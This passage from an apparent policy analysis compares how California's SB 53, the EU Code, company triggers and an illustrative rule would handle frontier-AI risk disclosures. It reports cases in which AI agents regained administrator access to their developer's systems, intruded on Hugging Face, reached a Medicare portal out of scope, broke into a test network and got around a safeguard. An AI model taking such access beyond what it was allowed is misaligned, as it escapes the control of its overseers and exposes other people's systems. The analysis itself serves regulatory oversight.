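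The illustrative rule makes the loss of evidence reportable, so a notice would have been due within five days of the test results that could no longer rule out Critical. If OpenAI had sent it on 7 August, the full assessment would have been due on 6 September. OpenAI reached its conclusion five days before that, so the two-step timetable seems workable for a finding of this kind.

Whether 7 August was early enough is less certain. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model had regained administrator access to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI says that model belongs to the same family as Astra but had different later training. A regulator could reasonably ask whether the incident should have cast doubt on Astra's rating in July, although a related model's behaviour is only indirect evidence about Astra.

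Uncertain notices are easy to misread. On 25 August, a week before OpenAI reached its conclusion, Fortune (2026) described Astra as having hit a critical safety threshold. A confidential notice would avoid this, but it would leave customers and other developers uninformed for a few weeks.

OpenAI's 2025 framework also had no level above Critical, so a successor such as GPT-6.2 Astra could not receive a higher rating, even though it broke into AISI's test network faster and more cheaply.

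### What each definition catches and misses

| Case | California's SB 53 | EU Code | Company's own triggers | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | No, according to a state official; arguable under the deception clause | Incident report within five days and an update for GPT-5.6 Sol, if the rules cover harm from tests | No clear duty | Notice within five days, possibly from 27 June, if OpenAI had relied on containment |
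| Medicare portal | No | Incident report within five days, if it was a serious breach | No clear duty | Notice within five days, if OpenAI had relied on agents staying in scope |
| Fable 5 bypass | No | Update only if the bypass undermined the justification | Can wait for a later Risk Report | Notice within five days, if Anthropic had relied on the safeguard |
| Astra's rating | No incident report; transparency report by release | Model Report before release in the EU | Results published with a major release | Notice within five days of losing the evidence, then an assessment within 30 days |

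SB 53's incident duty doesn't cover nearly any increase in risk that hasn't yet hurt someone: new capabilities, broken safeguards, escapes without injury and corrections to old estimates. The word "materially" is only part of the reason. Even if the deception clause used a precise number instead, it would still exclude three of the four cases, because they involve no known deception of the developer.

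The EU's Code covers more, but it misses increases in risk that don't undermine a vague or generous justification. It also barely covers a dangerous model that is still in the laboratory and has no Model Report, unless the model causes an incident or resembles one already on sale. Company triggers work best for disclosing a capability at release and worst for what happens between releases, particularly in a threat area that the company's policy omits.

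The illustrative rule depends on what developers have claimed and what they have looked for. The Medicare access would have gone unreported until August under this rule as well. The rule also applies to each developer separately. Suppose the yearly chance of an event with more than 50 deaths rises from 0.5 to 1.4 in 100,000 at each of five developers. Each rise is below the rule's minimum of 1 in 100,000, so none of them has to report. If those risks are independent, the total has risen from about 2.5 to 7 in 100,000, an increase that a single developer would have had to report. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed unauthorised access by their agents within a few months of one another, so a regulator should ask for the estimates behind unreported cases and add them up.
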